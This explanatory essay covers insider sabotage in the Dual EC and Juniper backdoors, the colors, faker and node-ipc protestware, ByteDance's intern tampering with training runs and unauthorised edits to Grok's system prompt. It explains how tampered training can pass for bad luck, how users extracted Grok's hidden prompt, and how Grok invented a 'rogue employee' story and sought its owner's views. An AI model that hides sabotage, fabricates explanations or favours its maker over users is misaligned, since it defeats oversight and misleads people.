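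### The Snowden reports and the evidence of intent

On 5 September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on an NSA signals intelligence (SIGINT) programme called SIGINT Enabling. According to one document, the programme aimed to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence technical standards. The Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found. It also reported that the agency had privately called its work on the international standard "a challenge in finesse".

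Within days NIST strongly advised against using Dual EC. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from its draft revision and told users to move to one of the other three generators.

Dual EC was in more products than its reputation would suggest. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* reported that 66 of 401 validated implementations of the NIST generators included it, and six of those included no other generator. It was also the default in BSAFE, RSA Security's widely sold encryption library. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. If Reuters was right, the payment would help explain why RSA chose a default about a thousand times slower than its rivals, but it doesn't show that the company knew of a backdoor.

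The mathematics of the possible backdoor is beyond dispute. It is also firmly established that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points, and that people on the standards committees knew of the possible backdoor before publication. The claim that the NSA kept *e*, or ever used it, is an inference, and no one has published *e*. An innocent explanation is possible, in which NSA staff picked a random number, computed Q, destroyed the number and then resisted changes in order to protect equipment already in use. But this doesn't explain why, if Johnson's email is accurate, the agency rejected an open way of generating Q and forbade him to discuss it. Together with the leaked documents, that makes the most likely explanation a deliberate backdoor, which would be sabotage in the full sense.

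NIST's role is less clear. Its director, Patrick Gallagher, told a member of Congress that "NIST would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard." Felten believed NIST had acted in good faith. Preneel thought it had been negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit.

### Juniper and the replacement of Q

The case of Juniper Networks shows one reason why even an American official should not have tolerated the risk of a backdoor that only the NSA could open. Juniper's NetScreen devices run virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that connect offices over the internet. In 2008 the company added Dual EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, with its own Q in place of the NSA's. In 2013 Juniper said the design was safe because Dual EC only supplied starting values to a second generator, and the device released only the second generator's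 output.

Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. The main routine was meant to produce its output in a loop that ran until a counter passed 31. But it first called another routine, which used the same counter and left it at 32. The loop therefore never ran, and the device released Dual EC's raw output.

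The same 2008 release lengthened the devices' nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs at least about 26 bytes to recover the state, so the old nonces would have revealed too little. The release also made the devices prepare nonces in advance, so they often generated a connection's public nonce before its secret number. An eavesdropper could then use the nonce to predict the secret. Public evidence does not show whether this combination was accidental or deliberate.

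In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney et al., 2016) describes two vulnerabilities. One let an intruder log in as an administrator. The other came from a change to Q, which *on juniper backdoor* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015) dates to 2012. Since the devices already revealed everything an eavesdropper needed, the intruders only had to replace a few constants with ones whose secret number, *e*, they knew. They didn't need to know *e* for Juniper's original Q or for the NSA's.

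The researchers tested the attack by installing their own Q on a real NetScreen device and decrypted a VPN session from its recorded traffic alone. This proves that the altered devices were open to eavesdropping, but not that the intruders read any particular message. Neither paper identifies the intruders, and Juniper declined to say more about the intrusion. It is also unknown whether anyone ever had the secret number for Juniper's original Q.

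### The 2014 review

In February 2014 Gallagher asked NIST's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how the agency wrote cryptographic standards. The board recruited seven experts: Felten, Preneel, Vint Cerf of Google, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, Ellen Richey of Visa, Ron Rivest of MIT and Fran Schrotter of ANSI. Federal rules on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one.

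The reviewers had one full-day meeting and a few calls, and relied mainly on what NIST told them. Nobody from the NSA attended the meeting, and the NSA was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release. The reviewers praised NIST's candour, and Cerf thought its staff were probably too hard on themselves. They disagreed about the NSA. Rivest thought the standard "almost certainly" contained a backdoor and Felten thought it "highly likely", while Lipner saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency to weaken it.

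There was much less disagreement about how NIST had failed. It had no elliptic curve experts on staff at the time, so its people concentrated on their own generators and left Dual EC to the NSA. In Felten's words, NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment". He also blamed the committee's reliance on compromise, which often leads a group to accept a proposal that one strong-willed member wants and that seems harmless to the others. NIST then adopted too much of the X9 text without questioning it. Its agreement with the NSA may also have contributed. The version in force from 1989 to 2010 froze disputed matters until senior officials resolved them, and Felten thought somebody might have read this as an NSA veto.

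NIST also kept poor records. Lipner found that it had answered objections informally and tracked them incompletely, so it later struggled to show who had decided what, and why. This also limited the review. Preneel couldn't tell whether the NSA had pressured NIST staff, or whether such pressure would have left any trace in the files.

In July 2014 the board recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve more outside researchers, keep better records and hold open competitions where appropriate. NIST could still take the NSA's advice, the board wrote, but it "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". Some reviewers went further. Rivest suggested an initial team of about 40 cryptographers, and wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether any other standard would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the NSA knew. Lipner wanted NIST to use only constants whose origin it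 could explain. Felten recommended designs that leave no room for a backdoor. For example, passing Dual EC's output through a one-way function would have hidden the state from anyone who knew *e*. A year and a half before Juniper's announcement, he also warned that letting vendors choose their own points gave a malicious insider at a vendor the same opportunity to create a backdoor.

### What NIST changed

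In February 2015, NIST responded with a seven-step process for managing a standard from proposal to retirement, with public involvement at each step. It promised to publish all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to hear appeals from people who thought it had broken its own procedures. It put an extra $6 million into cryptographic work and began revising its agreement with the NSA. Kelsey added that NIST would credit NSA co-authors and require public analysis of any algorithm the NSA designed. NIST finalised the new procedures in 2016, and it has since used an open competition to choose encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

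Before the review, the cr.yp.to blog criticized NIST's first draft of the new procedures for not acknowledging that a member could sabotage the process, and called on NIST to publish all its communication with the NSA immediately. Rivest wanted all such communication about standards to be in writing and on the public record. NIST's promise is narrower, covering only comments on drafts. Johnson's email about Q, a private reply to a colleague's question, became public only in 2014, and it isn't clear that the new rule would have made it public any sooner.

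Kelsey thought better procedures might help prevent another Dual EC but were mostly "not enough" without more independent expertise and a different culture at NIST. He said standards bodies were used to members pushing their own patents, but much less used to members who wanted the standard to be weak.

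## Open-source maintainers who sabotaged their own libraries: colors, faker and node-ipc

The maintainer of an open-source library, who looks after the code and publishes new versions, can often release a change without anyone else's consent, whereas the NSA needed the consent of several committees to get Dual EC into a standard. In early 2022 two maintainers deliberately broke libraries they controlled. Marak Squires sabotaged colors and faker, apparently over unpaid work, and Brandon Nozaki Miller sabotaged node-ipc in protest at Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Programmers call such software *protestware*.

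### How one person's update reaches thousands of programs

A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. JavaScript programmers get most of their libraries from npm, a public registry that the code-hosting company GitHub runs. npm distributes each library as a package, and anyone with publishing rights to a package can release a new version without a second person's approval.

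Many packages do very little. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (Tevarut, Reid and colleagues, 2025) classed 17.92% of npm's packages as trivial. The colors library puts coloured text in a programmer's command window, and faker invents data for tests. But packages use other packages, which use others in turn. In January 2022, 18,971 packages depended on colors directly and at least 42,000 more depended on it indirectly, according to *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022), a post on the programming blog research!rsc. Many people who ran those packages had probably never heard of colors.

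Developers usually state a range of acceptable versions for each library they use. By convention, a change to the last of a version number's three parts means a small repair, and a change to the first means that programs written for earlier versions may stop working. A program might therefore accept node-ipc 9.2.1 or anything later in the 9 series, but not version 10. When somebody installs the program, npm fetches the newest version in the range, even if it came out a minute ago and the program's developers have never tried it. By contrast, research!rsc describes a change to Google's core domain-name files that went through many tests and then reached four servers one at a time over 24 hours.

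Developers can *pin* a library to one exact version, but then they don't get fixes automatically either. npm can also use a "lock file" to record the versions a developer tested, but it ignored a tool's lock file when somebody else installed the tool. The blog recommended that npm install the tested versions by default.

### colors and faker, January 2022

In November 2020 Squires wrote on GitHub that he would stop supporting large companies "with my free work". They could pay him a six-figure yearly sum or *fork* his projects, meaning copy the code and carry on without him. The Register's *JavaScript dev deliberately screws up own popular npm packages* (2022) reproduces part of his April 2021 blog post, which said that most donations to faker came from fellow developers rather than companies, and that he had bills to pay and dependents. He said he had planned to sell an online service based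 on faker, but found that another company was using his code to build an identical one. The company did not reply when The Register asked about this, so Squires is the only source for that claim.

He broke faker first. On 4 January 2022 he published version 6.6.6, which contained no working code. He replaced the library's description with a question about the death of Aaron Swartz, an activist who killed himself in 2013 after prosecutors charged him with downloading millions of academic articles.

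About three days later he released new versions of colors that printed the word "LIBERTY" and an American flag, then filled the screen with garbled characters in an endless loop. The affected projects included Amazon's Cloud Development Kit and Facebook's testing tool Jest, according to Sonatype's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer*. At the time, colors had 23 million downloads a week and faker 2.4 million.

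Squires announced the problem himself, as though it were an accident. In the GitHub thread *Zalgo issue with v1.4.44-liberty-2 release*, he claimed to have been up all night looking for a solution. When users begged him to restore the previous version, he replied that he would rather fix the actual problem. Then he said he had to make soup for a church service and suggested that the other maintainers might help. A co-developer answered that Squires seemed to have removed the other maintainers from the project, and that the prank hurt volunteers like himself more than the big companies Squires was targeting.

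npm withdrew the bad release of colors within a few hours, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Developers, Who Work for Free, Are Discovering They Have Power*. GitHub told The Register that it had removed "the malicious packages" and suspended Squires under npm's policy on malware. The dates are awkward for GitHub, though. Slashdot's *Developer Who Intentionally Corrupted His Libraries* reports that Squires was already complaining on 6 January that npm had restored faker and GitHub had suspended him. If so, the first response left him able to publish a broken version of a library with nearly ten times as many downloads. GitHub restored his account within about a week but withheld his right to publish on npm for longer. He protested that this stopped him from fixing the bug.

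Eight engineers who had been using faker at work took it over, republished the old versions under a new name and resumed development. They asked the organisation that held the project's donations who was entitled to them, and its director replied that the funding belonged to the project, not to whoever currently maintained it (Faker, 2022). The engineers kept the continuing sponsorships but left the $11,652.69 already in the account to Squires and another former maintainer.

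*Going Viral* (2024) examined 146 code repositories whose developers had discussed the sabotage of colors, and found that only 15% dropped the library. The comparable figure for ua-parser, a library that outsiders had hijacked, was 82%. The difference is surprising at first, because a maintainer can change a stolen password, whereas Squires might sabotage colors again. One likely reason so few dropped colors is that it was simple and finished, so developers could pin the last good version and keep using it.

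Many users seem to have switched to the replacement package. DepScope's *colors*, an automated listing and not a strong source, showed 26.8 million weekly downloads for the original package in June 2026. The original was still at version 1.4.0, which predates the sabotage. DepScope's *@colors/colors* showed 48.7 million for the replacement. Each package had one maintainer.

### node-ipc, March 2022

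Miller's library, node-ipc, lets separate programs exchange data, and it had about a million downloads a week. Accounts of what he did to it often get the order wrong. Vice's *Open Source Maintainer Sabotages Code to Wipe Russian, Belarusian Computers* describes an anti-war message that came first and destructive code that followed. The security company Snyk compared the published versions, and its timeline, in Snyk's *Alert* (2022), runs the other way:

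| Date | Version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | 10.1.1 | Overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus |
| About ten hours later | 10.1.2 | The same; almost nothing changed except the version number |
| 8 March | 10.1.3 | No longer destroyed files |
| 8 March, evening | 11.0.0 | Put an anti-war message on users' desktops, whatever their country |
| 15 March | 9.2.2 and 11.1.0 | Put the message on desktops, now including those of users on the older 9 series |

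The destructive versions looked up the country of a computer's internet address and, if it was Russia or Belarus, replaced the contents of files with a heart emoji. A random number gave the code only about a three-in-eight chance of going ahead, so a developer who tested the library once could easily have missed the problem. Miller had also encoded the names of the two countries, so searching the code for "Russia" would not have found the relevant lines.

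The official public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2022-23812. OSV's *GHSA-97m3-w2cp-4xx6* (2022) attributes the malicious code to the maintainer and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2022-23812 Detail*, the US government's entry, confirms that this code was in node-ipc itself. The message came from a separate module, peacenotwar, which Miller published on 8 March and node-ipc then loaded.

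The message spread much further than the file-destroying code. The command-line tool of Vue, a popular system for building web pages, accepted any later release in node-ipc's 9 series, so its users automatically received version 9.2.2 on 15 March and found a file called WITH-LOVE-FROM-AMERICA.txt on their desktops. The game-development company Unity shipped the same version and issued a fix the next day. The file-destroying releases a week earlier were in the 10 series, so Vue's tool had not accepted them.

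Nobody knows how many people lost files. Snyk said the destructive versions were available for less than 24 hours, but that affected users had reported damage publicly. One school student claimed to have lost everything on a hard drive. The most serious claim came from a GitHub user who claimed to work for an American non-governmental organisation and said the update had erased evidence of Russian war crimes from a server in Belarus. *Russia's largest bank tells its clients to delay downloading software updates* (Gordon, 2022) reported that the user later withdrew the post and that no organisation came forward to support it. It would be unwise to repeat the story as fact, though it would help critics of protestware make their case.

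Miller denied everything except the message, telling Vice that "there was no actual code to wipe computers." In ITPro's *Open source dev attacked for spreading data-wiping 'protestware'* he said that, as far as he knew, no computers had been harmed, unless by people trying to discredit him. He also said that somebody had sent police to his home with a false emergency call. His denial that the wiping code existed is very hard to reconcile with the code that Snyk published and analysed. His claim that no computers were harmed could still be true, since writing destructive code does not prove that it destroyed anything.

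Miller also defended his work on GitHub as "public, documented, licensed and open source", according to *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* (2023). That is fair to version 11, whose documentation named the peacenotwar module and whose new series number meant that most programs would not adopt it automatically. But the new behaviour in 10.1.1 was undocumented, although that version's documentation did include an appeal for sponsorship. The code was public, which helped users catch it quickly. Snyk suspected that Miller withdrew the version because a user reported it on GitHub.

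The sabotage of node-ipc also harmed people who never installed it. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, told its customers to put off software updates or check the source code by hand. Few people can check source code, and those who put off updates also miss security fixes.

### Whose library is it?

Squires had many defenders. Slashdot's *GitHub Restores Account of Developer Who Intentionally Corrupted His Libraries* quotes an engineering director who was more alarmed by GitHub suspending someone for "modifying their own code in a project they own" than by npm reversing the change. In the GitHub thread, one user compared Squires to a man who still owns his house after years away, even though somebody else has lived in it and looked after it. Nearly every open-source licence also states that the code comes with no warranty, and companies that had paid nothing were in a weak position to complain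 about service. Squires had warned them more than a year earlier to pay him or fork the code.

All this supports Squires's right to stop working and to leave, which Hirschman calls exit. Another developer, Azer Koçulu, left in 2016 by removing more than 250 of his modules from npm, which also broke other people's software. But Squires stayed, and used a name that developers trusted to send them something he knew would not work. A disclaimer of warranty warns users that the author may make mistakes, and it is a stretch to read it as consent to deliberate harm.

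The house comparison also assumes that the library was his alone. According to zerokspot (2022), a developer's blog, someone with the username DABH had maintained colors since 2018, and Squires had made no change to the main code in that time. Squires still controlled the package's name on npm, which gave him power over users. Registries do not always treat such names as permanent property. *CHASE* (2026) explains that on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, a new maintainer can take over the name of an abandoned package. The RubyGems dispute of 2025 also concerned who should control a project's repositories and packages.

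Ownership is a much weaker defence for Miller. Whatever rights he had over node-ipc, he had none over the files on a stranger's computer.

Miller's critics also accused him of breaking a principle of open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of the term, says a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". *In War and Peace* (2022) reports that some practitioners doubted whether software that attacks people based on their country could still count as open source. The clause covers only the licence, not what the program does, so Miller may not have broken the rule as written. But the rule would do little to protect Russian developers if software could comply with it and still wipe their files.

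The March 2022 statement by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), *Open source 'protestware' harms Open Source*, called displaying anti-war messages a non-violent, creative form of protest that could be effective. It condemned the destructive code as indiscriminate, because an internet address reveals nothing about a person's politics. A hacker working against the invasion through a Russian connection could have lost files too. The OSI suggested that maintainers put accurate news of the war in the notes that accompany code changes, where Russian developers would see it. Gerald Benischke, a software developer who supported sanctions on Russia, wrote that injecting malware "no matter how well intentioned, is still injecting malware".

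The OSI's distinction leaves out consent. Miller's message destroyed nothing, but version 9.2.2 put it on the desktops of people who had asked only for routine fixes. A maintainer who can send them a peace message can send them anything, and they have to rely on his judgment about which causes justify it. One GitHub user complained that any library might now do whatever "some random dev on the internet" thought right. Thousands of maintainers can each act alone in this way, which makes the problem close to the unilateralist's curse.

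The argument about rights also involved a real grievance about money. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, wrote after the colors affair that open source needed better funding and that sponsors often overlook basic libraries because they are less visible. Some developers who disliked what Squires had done agreed with him about funding.

### How registries treat protestware

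It is hard to tell how common protestware is, partly because security databases file it with other malicious code. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) discusses node-ipc alongside packages that criminals made to attack companies. CNCF TAG Security's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer*, an entry in an industry catalogue of attacks, classifies the case under "malicious maintainer", a category that covers both greed and protest. Much of the original evidence is also gone. *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (2024) studies other cases because most of the history of faker and node-ipc had disappeared from GitHub and the wider internet.

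npm's response to Squires treated his protest as malware, whatever his reasons. A few weeks later it began to require two-factor login from the maintainers of its 100 most popular packages. This makes it harder for a thief to take over a maintainer's account, but it would not have stopped Squires or Miller, who were using their own.

PyPI, which hosts nearly 640,000 packages, has since set up systems for reporting malware and quarantining suspect projects. *CHASE* says packages that turn malicious in a later update are a continuing problem, and that PyPI still needs more automation to deal with them. Quarantine also depends on somebody noticing a problem. Users spotted the sabotage of colors almost at once because it filled their screens with nonsense. A PyPI package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service stayed up from March 2021 until researchers found it in November 2024, after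 37,100 downloads.

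## Staff who changed AI systems: ByteDance in 2024 and xAI in 2025

Marak Squires could argue that the libraries he broke were his own, but an AI company's models belong to the company, and many employees change them. In 2024 and 2025, two companies said that their own staff had abused their access to AI systems. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with a research team's experiments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disowned two changes to the instructions that govern its chatbot, Grok.

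Neither company described an organised faction. ByteDance blamed one person. xAI blamed one employee for the change it disowned in February 2025, but didn't say how many people were responsible for the change it disowned in May. Nearly all the evidence about the culprits comes from the companies, and both had reason to play down the incidents.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance dismissed an intern from its advertising technology team in August 2024, according to Chen in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The case became public as a rumour about two months later. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) traces it to a report of a security lapse that circulated on the messaging app WeChat on 18 October 2024. ByteDance replied on Toutiao, its own news platform, and confirmed that the intern had "maliciously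 interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, in Futurism's translation.

People on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and had cost about $10 million. ByteDance called such claims "seriously exaggerated", the technology news site Digit reported. The company also said that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. Some coverage, such as Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024), nonetheless linked the case to the training of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

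ByteDance first put a figure on the damage in November 2024, when it sued a former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan (about $2,760) in expenses and a public apology, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024). A company seeking damages has little reason to understate its losses, so the sum is evidence against the rumours of larger losses. But ByteDance had already told the public that the damage was modest, and a much bigger claim would have contradicted that.

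According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleged that Tian had tampered with the project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with resource allocation. ByteDance may have meant computing time, the resource AI researchers compete for most. A grievance against the employer is a familiar motive in studies of insider sabotage, but here it is only ByteDance's allegation. It is not clear how the lawsuit ended.

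In December 2024, while the suit was pending, a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. According to Yicai's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*, the paper was about a method of generating images, and ByteDance's commercial products and technology department published it with Peking University. The award has no bearing on whether Tian tampered with any code. But if ByteDance's account is right, the saboteur was an unusually capable researcher, and companies tend to give such people more access.

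The project had no reported safety purpose. The case matters to safety projects because people who train models for them use much the same methods and have the same trouble telling sabotage from bad luck.

### Why sabotaged training looks like a failed experiment

To train a model, a program shows it a batch of examples, measures its error, and slightly adjusts the model's millions or billions of numbers to reduce that error. The program repeats this many thousands of times, often on many chips at once. Even without sabotage, runs go wrong constantly. One faulty chip can stall all the others, a corrupted file can spoil a batch, and slightly too large an adjustment can make the error shoot up after days of steady progress. A saboteur can imitate any of these accidents. Because the mistake is usually in their own code, engineers who see the symptoms will usually check there first.

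Researchers don't know what result to expect from an experiment. When a finished product gets slower, its engineers can compare it with last week's version, but a new training method has no earlier version, and if it performs badly, the obvious explanation is that the idea wasn't very good. Training also normally starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs of identical code can produce different results.

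A saboteur who makes runs fail more often might go unnoticed for many runs. Suppose that one run in five fails for ordinary reasons and that sabotage doubles this rate. A team that makes ten runs will then see four failures on average, which it could easily put down to bad luck, because ten runs without sabotage produce four or more failures about 12% of the time. If the team makes fifty runs and twenty fail, bad luck is a very poor explanation, because fifty runs without sabotage would produce at least that many failures only about once in a thousand times. By then, however, the team has paid for fifty runs. The calculation assumes that the team knows its normal failure rate, which is doubtful for a method that nobody has tried before.

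A team that suspects tampering can rerun the experiment from a clean copy of the code. The repeat uses as many resources as the original, and a saboteur who hears about it can leave that run alone, which makes the earlier failure look random.

A machine-learning team at ByteDance seems to have struggled to find the source of the disruption. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays this from a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the company's own dates, which put the tampering in June and July and the intern's dismissal in August.

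### Grok and the critics of Musk and Trump

The changes to Grok were easier to identify because somebody had written them in plain English in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. The model receives these instructions with each conversation, so anyone who can edit them can change the chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without retraining the model.

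xAI released a new model, Grok 3, in February 2025. Musk promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", which is the nearest thing it had to a stated aim. On the weekend of 22 February, a user asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and demanded to see its instructions. They included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Al-Sibai, in *Get Grokked*, reported. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the screenshots to an X user known as Wyatt Walls, who also got Grok to ignore the order briefly and insult both men.

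Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed that the instruction had existed and said the company had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. It isn't clear how long it had been there. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Babuschkin told users that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that Musk was "not involved at any point". The employee had come from OpenAI, a rival that Musk co-founded and has feuded with for years, and "hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", Babuschkin said.

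Babuschkin's account of the motive is believable. According to eWeek, he said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. That same week, Grok told users that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said xAI had patched the problem. A newcomer who saw this might well have concluded that protecting the two men from embarrassing answers was part of the job. If so, the change was a sincere mistake of the kind the unilateralist's curse describes.

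Babuschkin also claimed some credit for the discovery, saying that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them and that the system was "working as it should". But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump, gets briefly censored* (2025) pointed out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. xAI's openness at that point depended on a user thinking to ask for the prompt and on Grok quoting it correctly, which chatbots don't always do.

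### "White genocide" in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, X users who asked Grok about ordinary subjects received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is very little evidence. A baseball podcast got such a reply when it asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). When other users asked about government health spending or a streaming service's new name, Grok began on the subject before switching to South Africa.

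The episode lasted several hours, and then somebody deleted many of the replies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May, the company announced that an "unauthorized modification" had been made to the prompt for the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the previous day. It said the change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's "internal policies and core values". The company did not disclose the wording of the change.

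Computer scientists had already suspected that someone had edited the system prompt. Two of them told 404 Media that this was how someone would change a bot's output in a great hurry, with no regard for the effect on everything else. In 2024, Anthropic used a more careful method to make a demonstration version of its chatbot Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. It found the parts of the model's network that represented the bridge and amplified them. Whoever altered Grok was either less skilled or in more of a hurry, and people noticed the change because it was clumsy. An instruction that applied only when users asked about South Africa might have lasted much longer, because few people would have found the answers out of place.

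### Who changed the prompt?

xAI's May statement, which VentureBeat reproduces in full, identifies nobody. The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, which told a user that one had altered its prompt without permission. That is not evidence, since Grok had no independent knowledge of events inside xAI and chatbots readily invent explanations. The phrase nevertheless affected how people described the case. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote that xAI had blamed changes "by an employee", which is more than the statement says. xAI also did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

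People in the industry had doubted the company's explanation since February. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Another user answered that of course they could not, and that Babuschkin was "literally doing damage control". An engineer at OpenAI, a competitor, accused xAI's managers of blaming an employee to protect themselves. None of the critics produced evidence of a different culprit. De Kraker's question is the most useful of these objections because it concerns xAI's procedures, which he had been in a position to know.

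Babuschkin's remarks make it harder to tell whether the change was unauthorised. He said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation but, according to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change. If reviewers were shown the change and let it through, xAI's process approved it, however carelessly. Both remarks could be true if the employee put the line in a larger update without drawing attention to it. Even then, the change passed the company's own review, so "unauthorised" is a doubtful description. In May xAI gave a different explanation, that somebody had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompts.

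Many people suspected that Musk was behind the change. He comes from South Africa and often shares claims that white people there suffer persecution, and he posted several more after the incident. That same week, the Trump administration had admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. But nobody has shown that Musk ordered the change or knew about it. One reason to doubt his involvement is that an owner could have told his staff to rewrite the prompt without needing to evade a review, though he might still have wanted to hide his role from the public.

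Only xAI's managers can say whether someone had permission, since they are the ones who grant it, and they would have had a strong reason to deny granting it once the replies had embarrassed the company. Companies normally keep records of who edited a file and who approved the edit. xAI could have made its account far more credible by publishing such a record with the names removed. The February explanation is plausible in its main points because Babuschkin gave a motive and some detail, but the May explanation is little more than an assertion that the company did not approve.

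### Did xAI keep its promises?

In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, which is similar to two-person approval, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

The first serious test came within two months, when xAI updated some of the code behind the Grok bot on X at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The next day the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said the update had mistakenly restored old instructions and had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company blamed the code and did not accuse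 any employee, so by its account this was an accident. The incident is still a fair test of xAI's measures, because they were supposed to catch bad changes of any kind.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. They identified three instructions as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to write like a human and keep the reply engaging. The company concluded that these lines led Grok to reinforce any leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

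Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found that the line about political correctness does not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published on GitHub, so reading them would not have warned anybody. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he noted that xAI was copying its prompts to the site by hand. He urged it to automate the copying, since outsiders can check the chatbot's instructions only if the published prompt is the one it is using.

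The promise of review is harder to judge. In July the instructions returned through a change to the surrounding code, which a rule about prompt edits alone might not have covered. Reviewers might also have approved all three lines, which look fairly harmless. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still just predicting the next word (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). This suggests that a reviewer would need to test a new prompt as well as read it.

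The monitoring team, if it existed by July, did not perform well. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies in the morning and began investigating at once, but the sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. did not end until 3 p.m. that day. The bot therefore kept answering the public for some hours after the company knew something was wrong. The team did not necessarily miss the worst posts overnight, since they may not have begun by then.

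xAI did better a week later. Users found that Grok 4, its newest model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when they asked what it thought. xAI explained that the model, knowing which company had made it, was trying to align itself with that company's views. It changed the prompt to require independent analysis and, as Willison (2025) confirmed, published the change on GitHub. If xAI's explanation is correct, a chatbot can favour its owner without any secret instruction to do so, which is a reason for caution about reading the February and May incidents from Grok's answers alone.

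By November 2025, xAI seemed to be keeping its promise to publish prompts reasonably well. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI regularly released Grok's prompts on its website and on X, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Anthropic published those for its Claude apps. In July 2026, xAI also released the code of a programming tool, Grok Build, including its system prompts, according to Willison (2026). None of this proves that the published prompts always match the ones in use, and a mismatch was the problem in July 2025.

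Outsiders still know little about the other two promises. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* states that xAI introduced round-the-clock monitoring and extra review, but it offers no evidence. The article is mainly about an August 2026 incident in which users, not staff, got Grok to repeat slurs about Musk by writing them into their own profiles. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had given xAI an F and reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". However, people who watch a chatbot's replies are not the same as a safety team, and xAI had not answered the institute's survey, so it may have staff the reviewers did not know about.

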